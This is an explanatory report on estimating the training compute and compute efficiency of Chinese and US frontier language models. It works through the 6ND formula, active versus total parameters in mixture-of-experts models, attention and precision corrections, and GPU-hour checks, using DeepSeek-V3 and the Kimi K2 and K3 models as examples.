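# Estimating the Compute Efficiency of Chinese and US Frontier AI Models, 2023 to 2026

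## What compute efficiency means and why outsiders estimate it

Compute efficiency is the capability that an AI developer gets out of a given amount of computation. If two companies build equally capable language models and one uses a fifth of the computation, that company is five times as compute-efficient. How Chinese and US developers compare became a public question around the start of 2025, shortly after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model that rivalled leading US ones on many tests and that it said cost about 5.6 million dollars to train.

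Outsiders have to estimate compute efficiency because they cannot look it up. Chinese developers publish enough about many of their models for outsiders to work out roughly how much computation went into them. The leading US developers mostly do not, so comparisons usually pair a fairly reliable estimate for the Chinese model with a much less certain one for the US model.

### Training a language model

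A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its parameters are the numbers adjusted during training, often hundreds of billions of them. It reads and writes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. In pre-training, the developer runs the model over trillions of tokens. The model predicts each next token, and an algorithm calculates how much every parameter contributed to the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. DeepSeek reports that it pre-trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024).

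Post-training turns the text predictor into something people can use. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems with checkable answers, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. The model has to write out every attempt, so the developer needs compute to generate a great deal of text as well as to train the model.

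Everything after pre-training took less than 5 per cent of DeepSeek-V3's training chip time. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, need more post-training. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the difference for Olmo 3, a fully documented US model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Post-training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version used 17 times as much energy as post-training the ordinary version, mostly because its attempts averaged over 10,000 tokens each. Even so, the reasoning version's own post-training took about 97,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour), compared with 1.12 million for the base model that both versions share. Olmo 3 is small compared with the leading companies' models, for which the proportion may be quite different.

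Olmo 3 is a dense model, meaning that it uses every parameter to process every token. Many of the large Chinese models use a mixture of experts instead. Each layer has many small parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a routing function scores them for each token and sends the token only to the few that score highest. If most tokens go to the same few experts, the others get little training and the chips that hold them sit idle, so DeepSeek-V3's training procedure keeps adjusting the scores to even out the load.

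A model's active parameters are the ones it uses to process a given token, and they determine most of the arithmetic. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in July 2026, sends each token to 16 of its 896 experts and so uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). News coverage tends to lead with the total, as *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* (Ji and Pedone) does. Using that total in a compute estimate would inflate the result by a factor of about 27.

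### Training compute and efficiency

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), single additions or multiplications, used to train a model. The usual convention, set out in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, is to count only the final version of the system and exclude experiments and abandoned runs, which belong to the wider category of research compute. For a language model, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens.

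The word "efficiency" needs more care, because researchers use it for two things. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, split the path from money to performance into two steps. An investment of *i* dollars buys a compute budget of *b* operations, and that budget yields performance *p*:

b = f_h(i)  and  p = f_a(b),  so  p = f_a(f_h(i))

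Here f_h stands for hardware price performance and f_a for algorithmic efficiency. The paper uses "compute efficiency" to mean the two combined, measured as performance per dollar. In one of its examples, training an image classifier to a given accuracy cost over 1,000 dollars in 2017 and 5 dollars in 2021. Cheaper chips and better methods together account for the drop.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses "compute efficiency" to mean capability per operation. Comparing Chinese and US models requires this definition, because developers in the two countries buy different chips at different prices, which complicates any comparison of capability per dollar. The paper expresses compute efficiency as a multiplier, so a developer with a factor of 2 gets the scores that a reference developer would get with twice the compute.

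### Price, running cost and dollars

Three other quantities regularly stand in for training efficiency in public argument, and none of them measures it.

The most visible is the API price, which is what a developer charges customers per million tokens to use a model over the internet. Companies consider competitors, margins and the number of customers who will share the fixed costs when they set it. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) compared price with training cost for 18 models and found that training cost explained about 22 per cent of the variation in price. The figure is imprecise because the sample is small, but it gives little support for inferring training costs from prices. People still make that inference. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*, written on the release of Kimi K3, presented the model's test results alongside a price 40 per cent below that of Anthropic's Opus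 4.8. The lower price gives customers a good reason to switch, but it isn't evidence of how Moonshot trained the model.

Even prices can be hard to compare. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, a US model of similar capability. DeepSeek charged more than twice as much for input tokens and about a quarter less for output tokens. Depending on the benchmark, its model cost from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more per solved task.

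The compute needed for inference, which means running a finished model, can fall much more than the compute needed for training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its next generation of models, describes a small version called V4-Flash with 13 billion active parameters. On short texts, V4-Flash should need about a third as much arithmetic per token as DeepSeek-V3. But DeepSeek trained it on 32 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as V3, so its training run took roughly three quarters as much arithmetic as V3's.

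Long texts widen the difference. DeepSeek redesigned the attention mechanism, which relates each token to the others in the text and needs more computation as the text grows. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent as many operations per token as the earlier V3.2, despite being larger. Developers do most pre-training on far shorter texts, where the redesign saves much less. In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, says Chinese labs have cut the computation needed for attention by an order of magnitude. Even if he is right, they do not necessarily train models with an order of magnitude less compute.

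Dollar cost is compute multiplied by the price of chip time. DeepSeek's figure of 5.6 million dollars assumes a rent of 2 dollars per GPU-hour, and at 4 dollars the cost would double with no change in compute. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took 63 times the dollar cost and 115 times the compute of DeepSeek-V3, and attributes the gap to DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design. That explanation looks wrong or at least far from complete, because a dense model with all 671 billion of V3's parameters would have needed only about 18 times V3's compute for the same tokens. GPT-4.5 was also the top performer in the most recent part of the data that Mertens and colleagues studied, so some of the extra compute produced extra capability, and neither 63 nor 115 is an efficiency ratio.

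### The developers and the chip controls

Most of the evidence comes from five Chinese developers. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing company, makes the Qwen models. Moonshot makes Kimi, and Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai, makes GLM. MiniMax, in Shanghai, sells models under its own name.

Among the US developers, OpenAI makes the GPT models, Anthropic makes Claude, Google makes Gemini, and xAI makes Grok. Meta published the weights of its Llama models and far more technical detail than the other four usually give.

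In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, a reduced version of a leading chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan said that Chinese start-ups were short of compute because of the controls, weaker domestic chips and much less capital, and that they were intent on getting more performance from what they had. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Yet Chinese models have trailed US ones by only seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI's index. High efficiency would explain the short lag, and would mean that the controls reduce China's AI capability less than the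 difference in chips suggests. Outsiders cannot determine efficiency from the spending figures, which also cover experiments and serving users.

### The calculation

An efficiency estimate needs a capability score for each model, a figure for its training compute, and some rule for combining the two. Consider two invented models. A US developer trains model A with 10²⁶ FLOP, and it scores 60 on some index of capability. A Chinese developer trains model B with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and it also scores 60. The efficiency ratio is the US compute divided by the Chinese compute:

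10²⁶ / (2 × 10²⁵) = 5

The US developer needed five times as much training compute for the same capability.

Real models rarely get the same score. Suppose B scores only 55 and, judging from other models, each doubling of compute adds about 5 points at this level. The Chinese developer would then have needed 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach 60. The 5-point gap therefore halves the apparent advantage, to a ratio of 2.5.

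If the US developer keeps A's compute secret, the 10²⁶ becomes an outsider's estimate that could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The ratio could then be from about 0.8 to 7.5, so it is no longer certain which developer is more efficient. A factor of three is not pessimistic, since *Estimation*, the documentation for Epoch AI's database of models, uses that margin for entries marked "confident". It uses a factor of 10 for entries marked "likely" and 31 for those marked "speculative".

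Comparisons also need to account for release dates, because training methods improve across the field by roughly 2 to 6 times a year, according to a 2024 study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If B came out seven months after A, general progress alone would be worth a factor of between 1.5 and 2.8. That could account for the whole factor of 2.5, in which case the Chinese developer would have no efficiency advantage, because techniques that both sides can use don't change their relative position.

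### Who makes the estimates

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, maintains a public database of training compute. When a developer discloses enough, Epoch prefers to count operations from the model's design and the amount of training data. Otherwise, it estimates compute from the number of chips, the running time and an assumed share of the chips' peak speed. For some closed models, it lacks the information for either method, so it infers compute from benchmark scores, based on how much compute other models needed to perform as well. These inferred figures can't be used to measure efficiency because they assume that the model is about as efficient as the ones it is compared with. Epoch advises leaving them out of any analysis that relates benchmarks to compute.

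Academic groups tend to study more models in less detail. Mertens and colleagues collected a benchmark score and a compute figure for each of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, which lets them separate the effect of the developer from the effects of scale and release date. They calculate compute from the numbers of parameters and training tokens, so the figure for a closed model can be no more accurate than the estimates of those two numbers.

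Developers know how much compute they use, but they choose what to disclose about it and which test results to report. DeepSeek judged V4-Pro to be 3 to 6 months behind the frontier on reasoning, while CAISI, using a broader set of tests that included unpublished ones, put the model about 8 months behind. Chinese companies are secretive as well as US ones. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, and Stanford HAI's account of the results describes the entire industry as systemically opaque about training compute.

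Industry analysts draw on interviews, customer data and company accounts. Much of their work concerns what customers pay to use models. Ameya Kanitkar of the measurement firm Larridin told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handle around 75 per cent of the engineering tasks it tracks reasonably well, at a fifth of the cost of US models. Financial filings can provide more information about development. MiniMax and Zhipu listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and Epoch AI used their listing documents to find out how much they spend on research compute.

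Governments can run their own tests, as CAISI does, although its evaluation of V4 Pro covers capability and price but gives no figure for training compute. They can also require developers to estimate training compute themselves. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission's AI Office within two weeks when a model passes 10²⁵ FLOP, and must keep records of how it made the estimate, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The European Commission's guidelines (2025) include an annex on what to count and how. A US developer that offers a large model in Europe should therefore have a documented compute estimate, even if it has never published one.

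## Counting training compute from parameters and tokens

When a developer publishes a model's active parameters and the number of tokens it trained on, outsiders can estimate the training compute with one multiplication:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters, and D is the number of tokens that the model processed in training.

### Where the six comes from

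Nearly all of a language model's parameters are entries in matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Each layer receives a token as a list of numbers and multiplies that list by its matrices. Each matrix entry requires one multiplication and one addition to a running sum, which makes two FLOP per parameter per token. For example, *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026) counts 6dm FLOP per token for a single expert, which has three matrices of d × m entries each and so 3dm parameters.

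This is the forward pass, the only part a trained model runs when it answers a question. Training adds a backward pass, which starts from the error in the prediction and works back through the layers. For each matrix, the training algorithm calculates how the error would change if the matrix's entries changed, which determines how to adjust them. It also calculates how the error would change if the matrix's inputs changed, because the calculation for the layer before depends on it. Each calculation takes about one multiplication and one addition per entry, so the backward pass takes about four FLOP per parameter per token. Adding the two FLOP from the forward pass gives a total of about six FLOP per parameter per token for training.

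Adjusting the parameters also takes some arithmetic, but only once per batch of tokens. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's technical report on the predecessor of Kimi K3, gives a batch size of 67 million tokens. Moonshot's adjustment method, Muon, needs several extra matrix multiplications for every matrix in the model, but these add well under 1 per cent to training compute because they are spread over so many tokens.

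In a mixture-of-experts model, N must count only the active parameters. An expert that the router does not pick for a token does no multiplications for that token in the forward pass. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, explains that the expert also gets no update from that token in the backward pass. The factors of two and four therefore apply only to the parameters that the token passes through.

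The inactive parameters still improve the model's performance. Moonshot trained small models with the same number of active experts but different total numbers of experts. To reach the same prediction error, a model with 8 times as many experts as it activated needed 1.69 times as much compute as one with 48 times as many. In an efficiency comparison, the benefit of the inactive parameters already shows up in the model's scores, so counting them as compute too would hide the gain from this design.

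### DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2

DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Moonshot usually rounds Kimi K2's active parameters to 32 billion, but its report also gives the more exact figure of 32.6 billion. K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens:

6 × (32.6 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) = 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Here is what happens to both estimates if someone uses total parameters by mistake.

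| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 32.6 billion |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.5 trillion |
| Compute from active parameters | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Compute from total parameters | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | 9.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Overestimate | 18 times | 32 times |

Mistakenly using total parameters inflates compute estimates and can also reverse the order of two models. K2 took about 8 per cent less compute than V3, but an estimate from total parameters gives it about 60 per cent more. Such estimates also put both models far above the European Union's notification threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, although each used about a third of that.

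Both companies released their models' weights, so outsiders can check N by counting the parameters. For D, they have to rely on the token counts the developers report, unless they can check those counts against the reported chip time.

### Attention and long texts

6ND includes the ordinary matrix multiplication in attention layers but omits the comparisons between tokens, which are usually the largest piece of arithmetic missing from the formula. In standard attention, doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons.

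Kimi K2 has 64 attention heads, the parallel units that compare tokens with one another. In the *Kimi K2* report, Moonshot calculated that doubling the number of heads would increase the arithmetic of running the model on a 128,000-token text by 83 per cent. The comparisons made by the existing 64 heads must therefore make up roughly 83 per cent of the arithmetic at that length, nearly five times as much as the parameters account for.

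Moonshot pre-trained K2 on sequences of only 4,096 tokens, though. That is 1/32 of the length, and the average token looks back on only half of its sequence. Dividing by 64 gives an addition of about 8 per cent to 6ND. DeepSeek-V3 has twice as many attention heads, so the addition would be about 14 per cent at the same length.

Moonshot also trained K2 on 60 billion tokens in longer sequences of about 32,000 tokens each. Attention takes much more compute at that length, around 60 per cent as much as the arithmetic in the parameters, but these tokens are 0.4 per cent of the total and hardly affect the result. It isn't clear whether the 15.5 trillion figure includes them and another 400 billion tokens from late in the run. If it excludes both, the estimate is 3 per cent too low.

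Newer Chinese models change the attention layers. Of Kimi K3's 93 attention layers, 69 use linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size running summary of the earlier tokens instead of the tokens themselves, so its compute per token doesn't grow with the length of the text. Based on Chen and colleagues' operation counts, these 69 layers add only about 0.4 per cent to K3's arithmetic.

The other 24 layers use full attention. Each of their 96 heads needs about 512 FLOP to compare a token with one earlier token and take in its content. Compared with the arithmetic in K3's 104 billion active parameters, the full-attention layers add:

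- about 2 per cent on texts of 8,000 tokens
- about 19 per cent on texts of 64,000 tokens
- about 300 per cent on texts of a million tokens.

If all 93 layers used full attention, the last figure would be nearly four times as high. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, Moonshot lengthened the training texts in four stages, from 8,000 tokens to a million, and kept the long ones to a small share of the budget. If 2 per cent of the tokens came in million-token texts, for example, they would add about 6 per cent to the total. Without knowing the share, outsiders can't calculate the correction, but it is unlikely to change the estimate by more than a few tens of per cent.

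DeepSeek and Zhipu instead use sparse attention, in which each token attends to only a selection of the earlier ones. If the limit is 2,048 tokens, for example, the compute needed to attend to the selected tokens stops growing once the text passes that length. This saving is partly offset by a lightweight scan of all the earlier tokens, which is still needed to make the selection. Chen and colleagues also point out that DeepSeek and Zhipu built their versions on a form of attention that needs about four times as much arithmetic per comparison. For pre-training on short texts, sparse attention makes little difference to 6ND.

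### Smaller corrections

The input embedding is the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. The model looks up one row per token without any multiplication, so strictly these parameters should not be counted in N. K3 has a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens and a width of 7,168, so its table has 1.15 billion parameters, about 1 per cent of the active total. The share is higher in smaller models, such as DeepSeek-V3, where it is about 2.5 per cent. The output layer, which turns the result back into a prediction over the vocabulary, is about the same size but involves a full matrix multiplication, so its parameters should be counted in N.

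Multi-token prediction, by contrast, makes the estimate too low. DeepSeek trained V3 with an extra layer that predicts the token after next, which gives the model more to learn from each position. The count of 37 billion active parameters excludes that layer. Adding one layer to the existing 61 and using the output layer a second time raises training compute by about 4 per cent.

These corrections and the attention term together raise the estimate for DeepSeek-V3 from 3.3 × 10²⁴ to about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the estimate for Kimi K2 from 3.0 × 10²⁴ to about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

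Models that accept images also have a vision encoder, a separate network that turns a picture into tokens. K3's encoder has 401 million parameters, or 0.4 per cent of the active total. K3 merges every four encoder outputs into one image token before passing it to the main model, so each image token requires four outputs' worth of encoder compute. This adds about 1.5 per cent to the compute for image tokens and nothing for text. Whether a developer's published token count includes image tokens has a larger effect on the compute estimate.

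Some developers also save memory by discarding intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculating them in the backward pass. Moonshot did this for parts of K2. The chips perform the recalculation, but the usual convention is to leave it out of the compute count because it repeats work already included in 6ND.

### Corrections that can double the estimate

Most of the large errors come from D. D is the number of tokens processed, but developers sometimes report the size of the dataset instead. A model that goes through a 10-trillion-token dataset twice processes 20 trillion tokens and uses twice the compute of a single pass. The K2 report avoids the ambiguity by describing 15.5 trillion tokens as the total processed.

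To test whether repeating text is a good use of compute, Moonshot trained an early version of K2 on the same material in three ways and measured its accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. Accuracy was 23.8 per cent after ten passes over the original text, 27.4 per cent after ten passes over a version that another model had rephrased, and 28.9 per cent after a single pass over ten different rephrasings. The number of tokens processed should have been roughly the same each time, so 6ND would give about the same compute for all three. The higher scores are a small example of higher compute efficiency, although the count leaves out the compute spent on rephrasing.

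Continued pre-training raises a different problem, because the new tokens account for only part of the compute behind the model. Developers often train an existing model further to avoid repeating the early stages. According to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), Moonshot built K2.5 by training K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens. That training took about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and including K2's original training brings the total to about 6 × 10²⁴. The total is the right figure for measuring efficiency because K2.5's abilities also depend on what K2 had already learned. Counting only the new tokens would make Moonshot look twice as efficient as it was, and the error would grow with each further generation built on the same base.

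Post-training compute has to be counted separately. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates attempts, which uses two FLOP per active parameter per token for the forward pass, and then trains on them, which uses six. Each token that goes through both steps therefore uses about eight FLOP per active parameter, a third more than in pre-training.

Post-training was a small part of DeepSeek-V3's training, but it may have been a much larger part of K3's. Moonshot trained nine specialist versions of K3 with reinforcement learning, then trained a single model to match all nine. Neurohive reports that Moonshot created 51 million sandboxes, isolated virtual machines in which the model could practise tasks, across K3's training and evaluation. That suggests a lot of post-training, but we can't convert the number of sandboxes into FLOP without knowing how much text the model generated in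 each.

### The Kimi K3 estimate

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), gave a total of 2.8 trillion parameters, with 16 of 896 experts active, but did not give the number of active parameters. In the announcement, the company also promised to release the weights by 27 July.

*Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, a news article from before the weights came out, listed the active parameter count as undisclosed and offered an estimate of 50 billion. The article does not explain where the estimate came from, but there is an obvious candidate:

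2.8 trillion × 16 / 896 = 50 billion

When Moonshot released the weights, the model card (Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*) gave 104 billion, twice the earlier estimate.

The dimensions on the card show the source of the error. Each of the 896 routed experts (those the router chooses among) has three matrices of 3,584 × 3,072 entries, or 33 million parameters in total. Across the 92 layers with such experts, that makes 2.72 trillion parameters, of which a token uses 48.6 billion. In *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, Feng and Bertoncini (2026), who adapted their company's training software to the model, also put the routed experts' share at about 49 billion of the 104 billion.

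The other 55 billion or so are parameters that every token uses. They include the attention layers and two shared experts in each layer that run regardless of the router's choice. They make up only 2 per cent of K3's total parameters but more than half of its active ones. Multiplying the total by 16/896 wrongly counts only a small fraction of them as active.

The same shortcut also underestimates the active parameters of earlier models. It gives 21 billion for DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion, and 22 billion for Kimi K2, which has 32.6 billion. Correcting for this known error, a factor of 1.5 to 1.8, would have given 75 to 90 billion for K3. The true figure was higher still, partly because Moonshot halved the width of the data going into K3's routed experts but left the shared experts at full width.

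Doubling N doubles the compute estimate for any given number of training tokens. The estimate also requires the token count, which Moonshot does not appear to have published. The model card doesn't give it, and neither do two detailed accounts of the 47-page technical report, Neurohive's and genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, although both cover the report's parameter counts and training methods.

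Suppose, purely for illustration, that K3 trained on 30 trillion tokens. With 50 billion active parameters the result is:

6 × (50 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) = 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

With 104 billion it is:

6 × (104 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) = 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

In this example, the correction raises K3's estimated compute from just below the EU's threshold to nearly twice that level. A model with 104 billion active parameters crosses the threshold if it trains on more than 16 trillion tokens. K2 had already used 15.5 trillion, so K3 very probably crossed it, even though its exact compute is unknown.

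The correction also halves any efficiency estimate that used the earlier figure. Someone who compared K3 with a US model in the second half of July would have credited Moonshot with twice the efficiency that the same calculation gave in August, even though K3's abilities had not changed.

### How errors combine

Because the formula is a product, errors in N and D multiply. If N could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 and D by a factor of 2, the compute could be wrong by a factor of 3. Both errors would have to be at their limit and in the same direction for that to happen. If they are independent, the usual method is to take the logarithm of each factor, add the squares, and take the square root:

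√((ln 1.5)² + (ln 2)²) = 0.80

This corresponds to a factor of about 2.2.

The errors in N and D are often not independent. An outsider who doesn't know D may estimate it from N, assuming that developers train larger models on proportionally more text. Kimi K2 trained on about 475 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, a K3 with 50 billion active parameters would have trained on 24 trillion tokens and used 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With 104 billion, it would have trained on almost 50 trillion tokens and used 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Because the compute estimate multiplies N by a D that was calculated from N, an error of just over a factor of two in N becomes an error of more than four in compute. There is also little reason to trust K2's ratio here, since Neurohive reports that Moonshot chose a new one for K3.

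Now that N is known, K3's token count is the main uncertainty. If K3 was trained on between 15.5 trillion tokens, the same as K2, and 50 trillion, which would match K2's ratio of tokens to parameters, its training compute was between 9.7 × 10²⁴ and 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A middle estimate of 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be within a factor of 1.8 of either end.

Epoch AI's narrowest confidence grade, "confident", allows for an error of a factor of three. The estimates for DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 fall well within that margin, because both developers disclosed N and D and the corrections to 6ND are about 15 per cent or less. The estimate for K3 would also fall within it if the assumed token range is right. The 50-billion error alone would not have put an estimate outside that margin, but it could have done so if the token count had also been inferred from the wrong figure.

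These errors carry over into other estimates. Epoch AI converted the FLOP figures in its database into dollars to estimate what MiniMax and Zhipu spent on final training runs, then compared the result with the companies' total spending on research compute. If a model's active parameter count were off by a factor of two, the estimated cost of its final run and that run's share of research compute spending would be off by the same factor.

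## Counting training compute from chips and hours

Developers sometimes publish how many chips they used and for how long. That gives outsiders a second way to estimate training compute, which Sevilla, Heim and colleagues set out alongside the method of counting operations:

C = chips × time × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

Peak FLOP/s is the fastest rate at which one chip can do arithmetic. Utilisation is the share of that rate used for the model's own arithmetic. The rest is lost while chips wait for data from memory or from each other, or do work outside the usual count, such as recalculating discarded results. Developers often report chips and time as one figure in GPU-hours. Multiplying this figure by 3,600 converts it to GPU-seconds, to match the per-second peak rate.

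Utilisation is usually the least certain part of the estimate. Developers rarely publish it, and Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22 of the models in its data.

### The H800

The H800 is the version of Nvidia's H100 that DeepSeek, MiniMax and other Chinese developers used to comply with US export rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes the differences. NVLink, which connects chips in the same server, runs at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900, and the chip is slower at 64-bit arithmetic. The slower connection is the important difference because language models train almost entirely on 8-bit, 16-bit and 32-bit numbers.

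The 16-bit peak is the same as the H100's. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put it at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is the "dense" rate. Chip makers also advertise a rate twice as high, which applies only when half the entries in a matrix are zero. Using that rate by mistake would double the compute estimate.

The export restrictions left peak speed unchanged, so they affect the formula through utilisation. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to the chips that hold its experts, and DeepSeek spread V3's experts over 64 chips in eight servers. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, this communication would have taken about as long as the computation. DeepSeek therefore limited each token to experts on at most four servers and scheduled the communication for one batch during the computation for another. It also assigned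 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to communication, which left fewer for the model's arithmetic. Even then, chips sat idle for about 2 seconds of each 20-second training step, waiting for other stages of the model to finish.

### Checking DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek reports 2.664 million GPU-hours for pre-training V3 on 2,048 H800s. If the chips had run at their full 16-bit speed throughout, they would have performed:

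2.664 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ = 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Parameters and tokens give 3.3 × 10²⁴, so the implied utilisation is:

3.3 × 10²⁴ / 9.5 × 10²⁴ = 35 per cent

This result is ordinary, since Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical for large training runs. If DeepSeek had reported only a third of its real GPU-hours, the same calculation would probably have given a figure near or above 100 per cent. Some people accused DeepSeek of understating its costs, but Epoch AI looked into it in January 2025 and found that the reported hours were, if anything, high for a model of this design.

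Zhao and colleagues later published DeepSeek's own measurements of 38.9 and 43.7 per cent. Both are for the same run at the same speed as the 35 per cent above, but they include attention, which 6ND leaves out. The lower figure counts each token's comparisons with the tokens before it, which brings the total to about 250 billion FLOP per token. The higher figure also counts comparisons with later tokens, which the model is not allowed to use.

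The measurements also include a speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million GPU-hours, almost exactly the reported total.

However, this agreement does not confirm that DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, because DeepSeek probably calculated the GPU-hours from the token count instead of adding up the time from its logs. It also gives a figure of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, and 180,000 × 14.8 is exactly 2.664 million. If DeepSeek did multiply these figures, the token count cancels out, and the implied utilisation would be 35 per cent whatever number of tokens it had claimed. The check shows only that H800s could plausibly train a model with 37 billion active parameters at the reported speed.

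Hours calculated this way would also exclude time lost to breakdowns and restarts. That time was probably short, since DeepSeek says it never had to roll back the run.

### Number precision

A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplication with 8-bit numbers, in a format called FP8, while most earlier models used 16-bit numbers. Multiplying two numbers counts as one floating-point operation in either format, so 6ND gives the same compute for both, and Epoch AI doesn't adjust for precision in its database. But the chip can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. The H800's 8-bit peak is therefore about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and V3's utilisation against that peak is 17 per cent.

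DeepSeek kept some parts of the model in higher precision, including the attention comparisons and the output layer, so neither peak fits the run exactly. These parts account for roughly 36 billion of the 250 billion FLOP per token. A chip running each precision at its peak speed would have averaged about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and V3's training run reached about 22 per cent of that.

In January 2025, Epoch AI arrived at another figure, 23 per cent, by assuming that DeepSeek used the plug-in card version of the H800, which has a lower peak speed. Zhao and colleagues have since specified that it was the faster server version, SXM.

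| Arithmetic counted | Peak used | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 6ND | 16-bit, server version | 35% |
| With attention to earlier tokens | 16-bit, server version | 39% |
| With the whole attention table | 16-bit, server version | 44% |
| 6ND | 8-bit, card version | 23% |
| 6ND | 8-bit, server version | 17% |

Anyone who uses one of these percentages to estimate another model's compute needs to apply it to the peak it was calculated from. Applying 35 per cent to the 8-bit peak would put V3's training compute at 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the correct figure.

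Training with 8-bit operations doesn't seem to be much less effective than training with 16-bit ones, which supports counting the two as equal. DeepSeek trained two smaller models on about a trillion tokens in each format, and the prediction error differed by less than 0.25 per cent. To keep the difference this small, DeepSeek's software moved the running sums to more precise circuits after every 128 entries, because the H800 keeps only about 14 bits when it adds up 8-bit products.

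FP8 therefore saved DeepSeek chip time without reducing the FLOP count. An efficiency ratio based on FLOP doesn't reflect this saving, although it was an advantage for a company short of chips.

### When the utilisation is unknown

For Chinese training runs, Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 0.15 to 0.35 in pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. The range is lower than Epoch AI's usual one because of the H800's slower connections and, they say, slower memory. They used the range to convert FLOP into the cost of chip time for MiniMax and Zhipu, but it can also convert chip time into FLOP.

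Denain and Wu used a Monte Carlo simulation to estimate how uncertain their result was. In each of 50,000 runs, the computer picked a random value for every uncertain input, including utilisation, and redid the whole calculation. The spread of the answers shows how uncertain the result is. They drew utilisation from a skewed bell curve (a log-normal distribution) with a tenth of its values below 0.15 and a tenth above 0.35, which gives a median of 0.23.

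V3 gives some idea of how well this works. If DeepSeek had published its GPU-hours but no token count, these assumptions would have given a middle estimate of 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with an 80 per cent chance of a value between 1.4 and 3.3 × 10²⁴. The figure from parameters and tokens is at the top of that range. Epoch AI's usual utilisation range of 0.3 to 0.5 would have given 2.8 to 4.7 × 10²⁴, which fits better. But DeepSeek put unusual effort into its training software, and other companies may well have achieved lower utilisation with H800s.

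In each of the 50,000 repetitions, Denain and Wu applied a single utilisation value to every model, because they reasoned that utilisation depends mostly on the period and the market. This is cautious when adding up one company's models, because errors in the same direction don't cancel out. It would be wrong for comparing two companies, because it assumes both use their chips equally well.

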